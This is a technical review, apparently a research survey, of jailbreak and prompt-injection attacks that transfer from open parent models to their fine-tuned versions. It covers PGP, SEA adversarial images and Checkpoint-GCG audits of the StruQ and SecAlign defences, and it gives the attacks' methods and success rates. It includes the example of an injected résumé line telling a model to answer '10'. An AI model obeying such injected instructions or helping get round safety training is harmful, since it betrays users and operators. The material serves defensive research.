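PGP compares the parent's hidden states for a harmful request with and without the added attack text. It searches for text that shifts those states in two directions at once. One direction is associated with jailbreaking the parent, and the other, which comes from the probes, is associated with transfer to the surrogates. The search uses only the parent's weights, and the attacker then sends the finished prompt to the target.

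The table below gives average TSRs over the five fine-tuned versions of two parents. GCG with full access searches on the target itself, so it shows what an older attack achieves without relying on transfer.

| Parent | Requests | GCG on the parent | GCG with full access to the target | PGP on the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B chat | AdvBench | 24.4% | 47.4% | 69.6% |
| Llama-2-7B chat | HarmBench | 25.0% | 48.8% | 73.6% |
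| Llama-2-7B chat | MaliciousInstruct | 12.6% | 33.8% | 85.8% |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | AdvBench | 12.4% | 38.8% (December version) | 75.8% |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | HarmBench | 24.2% | 70.0% | 67.0% |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | MaliciousInstruct | 10.0% | 29.8% | 86.8% |

GCG is a fairly weak attack, so the fact that PGP beat it in five of the six rows, even when GCG had full access to the target's weights, doesn't show that the parent's weights are more useful than the target's. A stronger attack can do much better with full access. AutoDAN succeeded on 99.4% of HarmBench requests when it could use the weights of DeepSeek's fine-tuned versions, compared with 88.2% for PGP without them. PGP also benefits from more access. Its average TSR on AdvBench rose from 69.6% to 79.4% when it could query the fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B and train the probe on their answers.

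Most of PGP's lead over GCG comes from breaking the parent more often. PGP succeeded on 87% of AdvBench requests to Llama-2-7B chat itself, against GCG's 45%. About 80% of PGP's successful prompts also worked on the fine-tuned versions, against 54% for GCG. Multiplying the two rates gives a TSR of $0.87 \times 0.80 \approx 0.70$ for PGP and $0.45 \times 0.54 \approx 0.24$ for GCG. With GCG's success rate on the parent and PGP's transfer rate, the TSR would be only 36%.

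An attack can work well on the parent and still transfer poorly. TUJA, another attack that uses a model's hidden states, broke the Llama-2-7B parent on 78% of HarmBench requests, compared with 87% for PGP, but its average TSR was only 31.8%, compared with 73.6% for PGP. About 41% of TUJA's successes carried over, compared with 85% of PGP's. This supports the claim that PGP finds prompts that are more likely to work after fine-tuning, although the two attacks differ in more than the use of a transfer probe. Several methods borrowed from attacks on image models, including one that adds random noise to the parent's internal states, also transferred much less often than PGP.

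The attacker doesn't need to guess what the company trained its model to do. Against the CodeAlpaca version of Llama-2-7B, PGP had a TSR of 76% with surrogates trained on general instructions and mathematics. The TSR was 72% when programming tasks replaced one of the general instruction sets. Against the Alpaca version, PGP had a TSR of 59% with one surrogate and 67% with three.

Tan and colleagues counted successes with HarmBench's classifier, which is built on a Llama 2 model and so is related to some of the targets. To check the classifier, two annotators read 50 randomly chosen answers that it had marked as successful attacks on the Alpaca version of Llama-2-7B. They found specific, usable harmful content in 37. The other 13 addressed the request but were vague or incomplete, often because the model stayed in a role-playing scene. If only usable answers counted, the 69% TSR on that model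 would fall to about 51%. The annotators didn't review answers that the classifier had rejected, and their categories didn't require them to verify that the instructions would work.

### Does the attacker need the right parent?

A strong enough prompt may work on many unrelated models, so a high TSR alone doesn't show that PGP exploits ancestry. The two versions of the paper report very different results on this point.

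In December, the researchers attacked the fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B chat with PGP prompts built on five other models. These prompts had TSRs of 0% to 4%, compared with 54% to 69% for prompts built on the correct parent. Even Llama-2-13B did not work as a substitute. Tan and colleagues concluded that an attacker must know the exact parent. In the revised version, however, prompts built on the wrong parent often have TSRs above 60%. Average TSRs with the correct parent range from 62.6% to 89.0%, so the advantage of knowing the parent must sometimes be small.

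A change in the prompts may explain the difference. The December attack chose tokens by gradient, as GCG does, while the revised one normally produces readable text. Many of the printed answers are role play, and a role-playing frame that works on one chat model may well work on another. A string of odd tokens is more likely to depend on the weights of the model used to find it. Ancestry also didn't matter much in the LIAR experiments, where the target's own parent produced no better suffixes than GPT-2 did.

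Readable prompts also evade simple filters. When the researchers blocked prompts whose perplexity exceeded a fixed limit, PGP's average TSR didn't change for any of the eight parents.

This makes PGP more dangerous in one respect, since an attacker who misidentifies a product's parent may still succeed, but it weakens the paper's main explanation. The original GCG experiment is still good evidence that fine-tuned models inherit specific vulnerabilities. For PGP, the evidence of inheritance is the difference in TSR between using the right parent and using a wrong one. The TSR alone overstates the effect of inheritance.

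### Other kinds of fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune models with cheaper methods than training all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, which made up about 0.06% of the model's parameters in these experiments. PGP worked about as well on LoRA versions of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models as on fully fine-tuned ones, which is unsurprising because LoRA leaves the parent's weights in place.

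Tan and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, using an existing reward model, to models they had already fine-tuned on Alpaca. In separate tests, they quantised the targets (stored the weights at lower precision to save memory) and added a watermark, a slight bias in word choice that makes a model's text recognisable. PGP remained effective in all these cases. Quantisation and watermarking are not meant to change which requests a model refuses, so they are weak tests of whether a company can remove an inherited vulnerability. Further reinforcement learning is a stronger test, but it was brief and applied to lightly fine-tuned models.

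The attack also worked when the parent model was a different size. On AdvBench, the average TSR was 78% for fine-tuned versions of TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), 59% for those of Llama-2-70B and 55% for those of Llama-3-70B. The researchers fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter models only with LoRA and acknowledge that full fine-tuning might give different results at that scale.

These models are small and mostly old by the standards of late 2026. The most recent of the eight main parents, Qwen2.5-7B, dates from 2024. Kimi K2.5, on which Cursor built Composer 2, has more than a hundred times as many parameters, and Cursor trained it far more than Tan and colleagues trained any of their targets. Tan and colleagues varied the learning rate and the number of passes through the Alpaca data, and the TSR changed little. They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on BIG-Bench Hard, which consists of difficult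 reasoning tasks, and PGP still had a TSR of 65%. But a longer run on a small public dataset is a poor substitute for a company's full programme of code training and reinforcement learning. The results are most relevant to a company that modestly adjusts an open chat model, which is probably common.

### When harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

Fine-tuning can itself weaken a model's refusals, even when the training data are harmless, so some of PGP's successes might not be due to the attack.

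*Safety Offset Learning*, published in October, cites 2023 work that found this effect in aligned language models, and later work that made it worse by selecting harmless examples that resembled harmful data in the model's internal representations or in the gradients they produced. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) applied a similar selection method to models that take audio as input. Fine-tuning on the selected harmless audio raised the rate of successful jailbreaks from single digits to as much as 87.12%.

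Fine-tuning can weaken safety even when the data aren't selected this way. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that ordinary LoRA training on GSM8K, one of the datasets that Tan and colleagues used, substantially reduced the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than training on harmful examples did. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) proposes that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a refusal mechanism near the model's output. This would also help explain why safety can be recovered afterwards, because the model could still have much of what it learned about harmful requests but no longer act on it reliably.

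Tan and colleagues checked for this problem by sending the AdvBench requests, without any attack, to the parents and the fine-tuned targets. The success rates were close to zero for both, and exactly zero for the two Llama 2 chat models, so the targets had not simply stopped refusing.

That baseline can't rule out a subtler weakening, since a model may still refuse every plain request but be easier to jailbreak than before. The GCG results are a better check. On HarmBench, GCG with full access broke the fine-tuned versions about as often as their parents (48.8% and 47% for Llama-2-7B, 70.0% and 68% for Llama-3-8B), and the rates differed by no more than two percentage points for any of the eight parents. On MaliciousInstruct, the fine-tuned versions were slightly more vulnerable, by nearly six points for Llama-2-7B. Weakened refusals may have contributed a little to PGP's success there, but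 far too little to explain a TSR of 85.8%.

The short, gentle training probably helped the targets keep their refusals. *RefusalGuard*'s results on GSM8K show that other fine-tuned models may not keep theirs, even if their training data look harmless. A test on a commercial product would need two controls: the plain requests, to measure how often it refuses without an attack, and prompts built on unrelated models, to measure how much the parent's weights contribute.

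### PGP-Guard

The usual defences did little against PGP. The table gives its TSR on AdvBench, averaged over the fine-tuned versions of all eight parents:

| Defence | What the company does | PGP's TSR |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 76% |
| Perplexity filter | Blocks prompts that are improbable as text | 76% |
| In-context defence | Puts examples of refusals before each prompt | 70% |
| Self-reminder | Adds a system prompt about answering responsibly | 70% |
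| Safety examples | Adds 1,000 harmful requests with refusals to the training data | 65% |
| Intent-aware training | Adds 1,000 examples labelled with the user's intent | 60% |
| Circuit breakers | Trains the model to disrupt its internal states when they lead to harmful output | 59% |
| PGP-Guard | Modifies the parent with a secret key before fine-tuning | 26% |

PGP-Guard is the researchers' own defence. A company that uses it first modifies the public weights with a secret key, targeting the internal representations associated with transfer, and then fine-tunes the modified version. The attacker has only the original weights, so directions that predict transfer there should be less useful against the fine-tuned model. Against this defence, PGP's average TSR fell to between 16.4% and 33.8%, depending on the parent model.

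PGP-Guard had little effect on normal use in tests on Llama-2-7B chat. Accuracy on GSM8K was 28.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and 29.3% with PGP-Guard, a difference the researchers attribute to chance. In programming tests, the share of valid Python syntax fell from 83.1% to 80.0% on CodeAlpaca, and a similar measure on CodeEvol fell from 100% to 96.1%. Tan and colleagues describe these losses as minimal, but the tests don't show whether the programs did what the user asked, which a company selling a coding assistant would want to know before adopting the defence.

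An attacker could try to imitate the defence by guessing the key. The researchers simulated this with ten random keys for each of three parents, fine-tuning a new surrogate for every guess. The best of the ten guesses had an average TSR of 29.9%, and each guess took about 12 hours of GPU time. The researchers argue that an attacker can't optimise against the defence without the key. Their argument is strongest if, as they assume, the attacker can't query the target. An attacker who can query it could train the probe on its answers. Training the probe this way made PGP more effective against undefended models, so it would be a harder test of PGP-Guard than random guessing.

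It is also unclear why the defence works so well. If it only hid the relationship between parent and target, PGP should still do about as well as it does with prompts from an unrelated model, which often have TSRs above 60%. But PGP broke the guarded models much less often. PGP-Guard may also make a model more resistant to jailbreaks in general, which would be a more valuable result, or it may make the model refuse more requests of every kind. Tests with other attacks, and with harmless requests that sound dangerous, could tell these possibilities apart.

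## Image attacks on fine-tuned vision-language models: Simulated Ensemble Attack

Tan and colleagues built their attacks from text. Many open models also accept images, and a company that fine-tunes one inherits the part that processes them. Such a vision-language model usually has three components. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors. A smaller network, the projector, converts these into vectors like those the language model uses for words. The language model then processes them together with the user's text and generates an answer.

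Images are easier to optimise than text. GCG can only swap whole tokens, but a pixel's brightness can change by tiny amounts, so the attacker can follow the gradient directly. Let $I$ be the image, $x$ a harmful request and $y^*$ the answer the attacker wants. The standard method, projected gradient descent, repeats the step

$$I \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(I - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_I \mathcal{L})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log p_\theta(y^* \mid I, x),$$

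which shifts every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that makes $y^*$ more probable. The clip keeps the pixel values within the valid range. An attacker who has a model's weights can nearly always break that model this way. An attacker who has only the parent's weights needs an image that still works after fine-tuning has changed them.

### Simulating many fine-tunings

In Simulated Ensemble Attack (SEA), Wang and colleagues look for a single image that makes private fine-tunes of a public parent comply with many different harmful requests, without querying the fine-tunes. An image optimised on the parent alone tends to depend on the exact values of the parent's weights, so SEA adds fresh random noise to the weights of the vision encoder at every step. In effect, it minimises an average over many slightly different models:

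$$\min_I\; \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[-\log p_{\theta+\delta}(y^* \mid I, x)\big],$$

where $\delta$ is the random change to the encoder. An image that works on many noisy copies can't rely on the details of any one of them, and may therefore also work on a real fine-tune.

This takes less compute than the method of Tan and colleagues, in which the attacker has to train surrogates. But random noise only roughly approximates fine-tuning, which changes weights in directions that depend on the training data. Wang and colleagues assume that a fine-tuned encoder stays close to the original, but they don't measure how much their target models' encoders changed.

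The noise also makes the search unstable. SEA therefore uses Targeted Prompt Guidance, which adds instructions to each request for how the model should begin its answer. This makes the desired opening more probable from the start.

### Results on Qwen2-VL

The parents were the 2-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2-VL. The larger one refused more than 99% of plain AdvBench requests, so it was already aligned, although the researchers call both "base" models. They fine-tuned both on MIS, a set of about 3,900 examples that teach a model to reason about safety, and made four versions of each parent by training different components.

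The table gives the ASR on AdvBench. For the ordinary image attack, it shows the best of four variants, which differ in how much they may alter the pixels.

| Components trained | 2B, ordinary image | 2B, SEA | 7B, ordinary image | 7B, SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the parent itself) | 94.8% | 99.7% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Language model | 52.2% | 98.9% | 70.8% | 93.1% |
| Language model and projector | 46.7% | 99.2% | 65.3% | 92.6% |
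| Language model and vision encoder | 0% | 96.7% | 0% | 89.2% |
| All three | 0% | 96.4% | 0% | 86.5% |

Ordinary adversarial images failed completely whenever the vision encoder was fine-tuned. If the encoder is frozen, an adversarial image produces the same vectors as before fine-tuning, and training the projector made little difference to the attack. A company that freezes the encoder is therefore vulnerable even to the simpler attack.

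SEA needs both its text guidance and its noise. On the fully fine-tuned 7B model, its ASR fell from 86.5% to 17.7% without the text guidance, and to 1.9% without the noise. The text guidance alone, with no adversarial image, also scored 1.9%, so an image made without noise added nothing to the ASR. The ASR fell less on a 7B model fully fine-tuned on OmniAlign-V, a general set of 205,000 questions and answers about images. It dropped from 91.2% to 52.5% without the guidance, and to 26.4% without the noise.

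The researchers used 50 AdvBench requests to make the image and tested it on all 520, including those 50. This overlap has little effect on the ASR, because even if all 50 succeeded, the ASR on the other 470 would still be about 85%.

A bigger problem is that the scoring rule requires the response to start with the intended agreeable opening. SEA's text guidance tells the model to start that way, but the ordinary images came without that guidance. A model could also give the opening and then write nothing harmful, so 86.5% isn't the share of requests that produced usable instructions.

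The same rule may make ordinary images look weaker than they are. On a 7B model whose language model alone had been fine-tuned on OmniAlign-V, one ordinary image had an ASR of only 3.5%, although the model failed to refuse 91% of the requests. Wang and colleagues attribute most of this to the fine-tuning, which had weakened the model's refusals, but without an attack the model failed to refuse only 45% of the requests. The image's optimisation may have caused much of the increase without producing the expected opening, or any strange image might have had the same effect. Testing a random, unoptimised image would distinguish these possibilities.

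A test that used the image without the text guidance provides better evidence for SEA. The researchers gave the fully MIS-trained 7B model 1,225 text fragments chosen to provoke toxic continuations. Detoxify, an automatic classifier, found some form of toxicity in 5.4% of the continuations without an attack and 49.5% with SEA. Ordinary images lowered the rate. The SEA image thus influences the fine-tuned model even when the prompt doesn't ask for a particular opening. But the researchers had optimised the image partly to elicit a set of toxic sentences, so the test is stronger evidence that SEA can elicit abusive language than that it can elicit dangerous instructions.

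All these targets were fine-tuned from one model family on fairly small training sets. The images transferred poorly to GPT-4o and even to Qwen2.5-VL, the next generation of the same family. The method also did poorly when Tan and colleagues adapted it to text, with average transfer success rates of 13% to 40%, depending on the parent model.

### Failures to transfer between models

A year earlier, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, had tested image attacks on more than 40 open models. They optimised images on 30 of them, one model at a time. Every image jailbroke the model it was made for, but none worked on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or language model. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also counts access to a single component,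 such as the encoder, as "gray-box" access. Such access can be enough to make several models misinterpret an image, but it wasn't enough to make these jailbreaks transfer.

Optimising against several models at once didn't help the images transfer to other models either. The researchers tried this with three groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group about as quickly as it would have jailbroken one, but it jailbroke no model outside the group.

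Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image gives the search too much freedom. A 20-token GCG suffix has roughly $10^{100}$ possible values, while a 512-by-512-pixel colour image has roughly $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$. The search can therefore find an image that exploits the peculiarities of eight models at once, without finding a weakness that other models share.

The researchers then tried models that were much more alike. They used Claude 3 Opus to rate how harmful and helpful each answer was.

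- Three targets had started from the same weights as the attacked model, but their training included additional data. The image raised their scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model.
- In another test, the targets were later checkpoints of the attacked model itself. The effect shrank as training continued. After three passes through the data instead of one, the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack.
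- One target had the same starting weights, but its developers had trained the projector alone before training it together with the language model. The image had no effect on it.

Finally, they made attack images on one, two or eight close relatives of a target at the same time. The images transferred better when more relatives were used, and with eight the score was close to its maximum. The exception was again the model whose projector had been trained separately, which resisted even the images made on eight relatives.

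### Do the two results conflict?

The two papers' results mostly agree. In both, ordinary image attacks become less effective as the target becomes less like the model they were developed on. Wang and colleagues took the idea for SEA from the experiment with eight near-copies of the target. Few attackers have that many near-copies of a private model, but anyone who has the parent model can make as many noisy copies of it as they like.

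The model that resisted every attack doesn't contradict SEA either. Training its projector separately had much the same effect as starting from a different projector, whereas a fine-tune of Qwen2-VL starts from its parent's projector. Random noise around the parent's weights can simulate small changes, but probably not a projector that developed differently from the beginning.

Schaeffer and colleagues needed several separately trained relatives to get strong transfer, while SEA needs one parent. Part of the difference may come from SEA's text guidance and more lenient scoring. Running SEA on the models from the 2024 study, with the same judge for both attacks, would show how much the noise contributes.

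A follow-up by some of the same researchers supports the distinction between related and unrelated models. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) optimised "soft prompts", sequences of vectors fed directly into a language model in place of words. An attacker can adjust their values continuously, as with images. The soft prompts almost never worked on independently trained models, but they transferred consistently among 13 versions of one Llama 3 model, most of them fine-tuned on one of three datasets. The fine-tuning was short, at most 800 steps, so this doesn't show that soft prompts would still work after heavy training.

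Gupta and colleagues also attacked 16 vision-language models from the suite that the 2024 study had mainly used, using GCG suffixes instead of images. The suffixes often transferred to other models in the suite, though success rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Transfer seemed stronger between models that shared a language model. Text attacks could therefore transfer between models in the 2024 study, even though image attacks had not.

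*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) reports a similar contrast for images that control what an AI agent does on a website. An image optimised on Phi-3 Vision worked 88.3% of the time on its successor, Phi-3.5 Vision, but only 15% and 4.5% of the time on two versions of LLaVA, an unrelated model.

However, images can transfer between unrelated models if the attacker restricts the search. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) optimised an image on Qwen2-VL 7B, one of the parent models in the SEA experiments. During the search, they randomly rotated, scaled and moved the image, penalised fine-grained pixel noise, and rewarded answers for having the right meaning instead of matching one exact wording. The resulting image contained shapes that resembled letters.

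On AdvBench, adding this image to the attack's text raised the success rate from 0.4% to 35.8% on Qwen2.5-VL, and from 2.1% to 30.0% on GLM-4.1V, a model from another developer. LLaVA's rate was higher, at 92.9%, but the text alone had already reached 91.2%. When Cui and colleagues removed the restrictions on the image, the rates on Qwen2.5-VL and GLM-4.1V fell to 2.3% and 9.4%, which fits the suggestion that too much freedom prevents transfer. Since an image can transfer to another developer's model, its success on a fine-tuned model doesn't by itself show that the model inherited a weakness from its parent. SEA's poor transfer to Qwen2.5-VL and GPT-4o is therefore useful evidence that its success on the fine-tunes depends on ancestry.

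### Fine-tuned mixture-of-experts models

*Misrouter* makes a related comparison for text attacks on mixture-of-experts models. The researchers optimised prompts on six open models, then tried them on a fine-tuned version of each and on six commercial services. Most of the services came from the same developers as the open models, but none was a fine-tune of the open model attacked. The researchers did not test the prompts on strictly unrelated models.

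These are average success rates on AdvBench over the six targets of each kind:

| Attack | Fine-tuned versions | Commercial services |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouter | 38% | 4% |
| GCG | 29% | 0% |
| FFA, a hand-designed prompt that uses no weights | 47% | 35% |

Both attacks that use the open model's weights, Misrouter and GCG, worked far better on its fine-tuned versions than on the commercial services. The services may have been harder to break for other reasons, since they differ in size and safety training and may filter their inputs. FFA provides a rough check on this because it doesn't depend on a parent model. Its average success rate fell by only a quarter, but results varied greatly between pairs. Between the fine-tuned Qwen1.5 and the service Qwen-Turbo, Misrouter's success rate fell from 88% to 8% and FFA's from 98% to 20%, so that pair is weak evidence that ancestry matters. The DeepSeek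 pair is stronger evidence. Misrouter fell from 58% on the fine-tuned version to 2% on the commercial service, and GCG from 46% to 0%, while FFA rose from 90% to 96%.

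## Auditing a defence with its own training checkpoints: Checkpoint-GCG

The attackers described so far had the parent model, or a substitute for it, but none of the developer's versions between the parent and the target. Fine-tuning turns the parent into the target through hundreds or thousands of weight updates, and developers often save checkpoints along the way, for example so they can resume an interrupted run.

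Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) used a defended model's training checkpoints to find attacks that ordinary GCG misses. They posted the paper in May 2025 as *Alignment Under Pressure*, and its current title is *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*. Few attackers will have a developer's checkpoints, but an auditor wants to know whether a successful attack exists, preferably before somebody else finds one. An auditor can also try anything an outsider can, so the extra access only makes the search more thorough.

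### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Most of the audit concerns prompt injection. An application built on a language model usually combines an instruction from its developer with data from elsewhere, such as a web page or an email. In a prompt injection, an attacker writes an instruction into the data, and the model follows it. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a company that has a model score résumés from 1 to 10, and an applicant who adds a line in tiny print telling the model to answer "10".

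A jailbreak involves a provider and a user who wants something the provider has forbidden, while a prompt injection involves the provider, the application's developer and whoever supplies the data. The injected instruction can be harmless in itself, such as an instruction to print "10", so safety alignment doesn't train the model to refuse it. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, tested two aligned chat models without any further defence. The strongest attack made one follow an injected instruction 89% of the time and the other 97%.

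Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap. In their survey *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) count a prompt injection as a jailbreak only if it bypasses an explicit safety policy. The line in the résumé doesn't bypass one. GCG works for both kinds of attack, because it only needs a text that the attacker wants the model to produce.

### The defences: StruQ and SecAlign

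StruQ and SecAlign train a model to follow instructions in one part of its input and ignore them in another. Software in front of the model puts the developer's instruction and the data into separate sections, marked with reserved tokens. It removes those tokens from the data so an attacker can't fake the start of a new section. StruQ then fine-tunes the model on ordinary examples and on examples with an extra instruction in the data, where the target output is a response to the developer's instruction only.

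SecAlign also shows the model the wrong answer. For an input $x$ that contains an injection, let $y_w$ be the answer to the real instruction and $y_l$ the answer to the injected one. SecAlign applies direct preference optimization to the pair:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

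Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, and $\sigma$ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The two ratios are the same implicit rewards that can serve as a rough judge of harmful output. The loss falls as the model prefers $y_w$ over $y_l$ more strongly than $p_{\text{ref}}$ does. Chen and colleagues argue that StruQ's training isn't enough because a model can write so many different answers that making the right one more probable has little effect on the probability of any particular wrong one. In a test on Llama-7B, the average log-probability of the answer to the injection was about −140 after StruQ and −300 after SecAlign.

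In its developers' tests, StruQ cut the success rate of every hand-written attack to below 2%, but it cut GCG's only from 97% to 58% on a Llama model, and they said the defence was not yet fully secure. SecAlign looked much stronger when its developers tested it against GCG, AdvPrompter and NeuralExec, which searches for a single attack text that works on many inputs. The strongest of the three attacks succeeded 1% of the time on Mistral-7B Instruct and 8% on Llama-3-8B Instruct, compared with 27% and 45% under StruQ. SecAlign's developers concluded that it generalises well to "unknown and yet-to-come attacks".

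### From one checkpoint to the next

The idea behind Checkpoint-GCG appeared earlier in a jailbreak attack. In *Functional Homotopy* (ICLR 2025), Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues turned one hard search into a series of easier ones. They fine-tuned the target model to comply with harmful requests and saved the versions in between. They then attacked these versions in reverse order, from the weakest to the original target, starting each search from the suffix that had worked on the version attacked just before.

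The test used 200 harmful requests and changed the suffix by random token swaps. After 1,000 rounds, the attack succeeded against Llama-2-7B on 99.5% of the requests, compared with 37.5% when the same kind of search started directly on the target. On Llama-3-8B, the rates were 76.5% and 47.0%. GCG, which also uses gradients, reached 63.5% on Llama-2-7B and 59.0% on Llama-3-8B. Using the weakened versions therefore raised the success rate much more than using gradients did.

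Checkpoint-GCG works through the checkpoints from the developer's own training in order, rather than undoing that training. Yang and colleagues first use GCG to find a suffix that makes the model from before the defensive fine-tuning follow an injected instruction. They then use that suffix to start a search on a slightly later checkpoint, and repeat this with each new suffix until they reach the finished model.

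To see why this helps, let $f(s;\theta)$ be the log-probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces the attacker's text when the prompt contains the suffix $s$. A training update with step size $\eta$ and loss $\ell$ changes the weights to $\theta'$, and

$$f(s;\theta') \approx f(s;\theta) - \eta\, \nabla_\theta f(s;\theta)^\top \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta).$$

The defence trains the model not to produce such text, so the two gradients usually point in similar directions and their product is positive. Each update then makes the suffix slightly less effective. Suppose a suffix works with probability 0.90, and the training between two checkpoints lowers its log-probability by 0.5. The suffix now works with probability 0.55, and a few token swaps may bring it back to 0.90. After ten such intervals without any swaps, the probability would be 0.006. An attacker who starts on the finished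 model with a row of exclamation marks similarly has little to guide the search, because almost any single swap leaves the probability close to zero.

Yang and colleagues call their explanation a heuristic. Tokens can't change gradually, so nothing guarantees that a good suffix for the next checkpoint is only a few swaps away. But they found some evidence for it when they gave the finished model the suffixes from successive checkpoints and examined its attention, the internal weighting that determines how much each part of the input influences the next token. Later suffixes shifted more of the model's attention from the user's instruction to the injected one, even though the search had not yet reached the finished model.

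### Results on the two defences

The researchers didn't have the developers' checkpoints, so they repeated the published training on three chat models and saved their own. For each combination of defence and model, they tested 50 inputs containing an injected instruction to print a certain word, and counted an attack as successful if the answer began with that word. This test needs no judge model, so it avoids the judging errors that distort many jailbreak results.

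| Defence and model | GCG, as SecAlign's developers reported | GCG, repeated | GCG with as many steps as Checkpoint-GCG | Checkpoint-GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ, Llama-3-8B | 4% | 26% | 50% | 100% |
| StruQ, Mistral-7B | 15% | 88% | 90% | 100% |
| StruQ, Qwen2-1.5B | not tested | 48% | 52% | 90% |
| SecAlign, Llama-3-8B | 0% | 6% | 12% | 88% |
| SecAlign, Mistral-7B | 1% | 18% | 22% | 96% |
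| SecAlign, Qwen2-1.5B | not tested | 32% | 32% | 84% |

Even ordinary GCG did better than the developers had reported. Yang and colleagues found that the original code optimised each suffix with one prompt template and tested it with another, which probably made the defences look stronger than they were. The result of the repeat test for StruQ on Llama-3 is uncertain because the paper gives it as 26% in one place and 42% in another.

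When ordinary GCG was given as many steps as Checkpoint-GCG, its success rate rose by at most six percentage points in five of the six cases. The exception was again StruQ on Llama-3, where it rose to 50%. Against SecAlign, Checkpoint-GCG still led by at least 52 points on every model, so most of its advantage comes from where each search starts.

On Llama-3 with SecAlign, almost half of Checkpoint-GCG's successful attacks needed fewer than 1,000 steps in total across all checkpoints. At about three seconds a step, that is less than 50 minutes on one A100 GPU. Other attacks took several thousand steps.

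Without checkpoints, improved versions of GCG succeeded at most 16% of the time on the same model. Two versions reached 16%, one by starting from a suffix that had already worked on another input and the other by swapping several tokens at a time. Checkpoints also helped when GCG was replaced with BEAST, a search that doesn't use gradients. On 20 inputs, BEAST succeeded 80% of the time with checkpoints and never without them.

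Making a model print one word is easier than making an AI agent send a private file to a stranger, which may take several correct actions in a row. The success rates therefore don't measure how much damage an attacker could do. But SecAlign failed the same test that its developers had relied on as evidence of its security.

### Unfamiliar inputs and models without checkpoints

In these experiments the attacker knew the whole prompt, including the user's instruction. Yang and colleagues also looked for universal suffixes, which work without this knowledge. They optimised one suffix on ten inputs and tested it on 198 others. Against SecAlign, it succeeded on 75% of them with Llama-3, 90% with Mistral and 78% with Qwen2. Ordinary GCG, run for the same number of steps, never exceeded 3.5%. On 500 inputs from a different dataset, the rates were 40%, 89% and 79%, so only the Llama-3 suffix became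 much less effective.

An attacker who has a universal suffix can use it without any checkpoints. The researchers tested this on a defended model that Meta had recently released. A suffix developed on similar models succeeded about 64% of the time, without access to the target's weights or checkpoints. This is the result closest to an attack on a real product. An attacker could apply a published defence to a public parent model, save the checkpoints, use them to develop a suffix, and try it on a company's model. As with the prompts that Tan and colleagues built on parent models, success probably depends on how closely the attacker's model resembles the target.

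### Defences against jailbreaks

The evidence for jailbreaks is thinner. Yang and colleagues further trained Llama-3-8B Instruct on data that included 2,000 examples of refusals, then attacked the resulting model with a much shorter suffix. Ordinary GCG succeeded on 56% of requests and Checkpoint-GCG on 68%, counting any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. The average StrongREJECT score was 0.34 for ordinary GCG and 0.50 for Checkpoint-GCG. An early version of the experiment, with only ten requests, showed a larger gain, from 20% to 60%.

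Ordinary GCG was limited to 500 steps here, so some of the gain may come from extra computation and not from the checkpoints. The first checkpoint was already an aligned chat model, so the experiment tests an additional layer of safety training, not the whole process that turns a base model into one that refuses. A fuller test is possible when developers publish several stages of training, as the Allen Institute does for OLMo, although the published checkpoints may be too far apart for a suffix that works on one to keep working on the next.

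### Using the attacks to improve the defence

A developer can also train the model on the attacks the audit finds, as a single round of adversarial training. Yang and colleagues added successful suffixes for 30 inputs to SecAlign's training on Llama-3, then attacked the new model on 20 other inputs. Checkpoint-GCG's success rate fell from 100% to 50%. Training on suffixes from ordinary GCG instead reduced it only to 85%, and training on the injected instruction without a suffix reduced it only to 95%. The stronger attack therefore gave more useful training examples, but training and testing used the same injected instruction, so the improvement may not extend to other instructions.

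Other researchers have found that models trained to resist prompt injection often react to superficial signs of an attack, which can lead them to reject harmless text. In some models, the rejection rate for harmless text rose from under 10% to as much as 90% when the text came late in the prompt. Adding a single token common in attacks also made models reject more harmless inputs.

### Is the access unrealistic?

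One objection to the audit is that real attackers don't have checkpoints, so a defence that fails only against attackers who have them might still protect a product well. SecAlign's developers already thought their own tests were generous to the attacker, because GCG needs the finished model's weights, which they said real attackers typically lack.

An attack can fail even when a successful one exists, so a search's success rate is only a lower bound on the share of inputs for which some suffix breaks the defence. For SecAlign on Llama-3, ordinary GCG showed that this share was at least 6% of the inputs tested, and Checkpoint-GCG showed that it was at least 88%. The suffixes Checkpoint-GCG found work on the finished model whether or not the person using them has the checkpoints. Checkpoints only make these suffixes easier to find, and a better search might find them without checkpoints.

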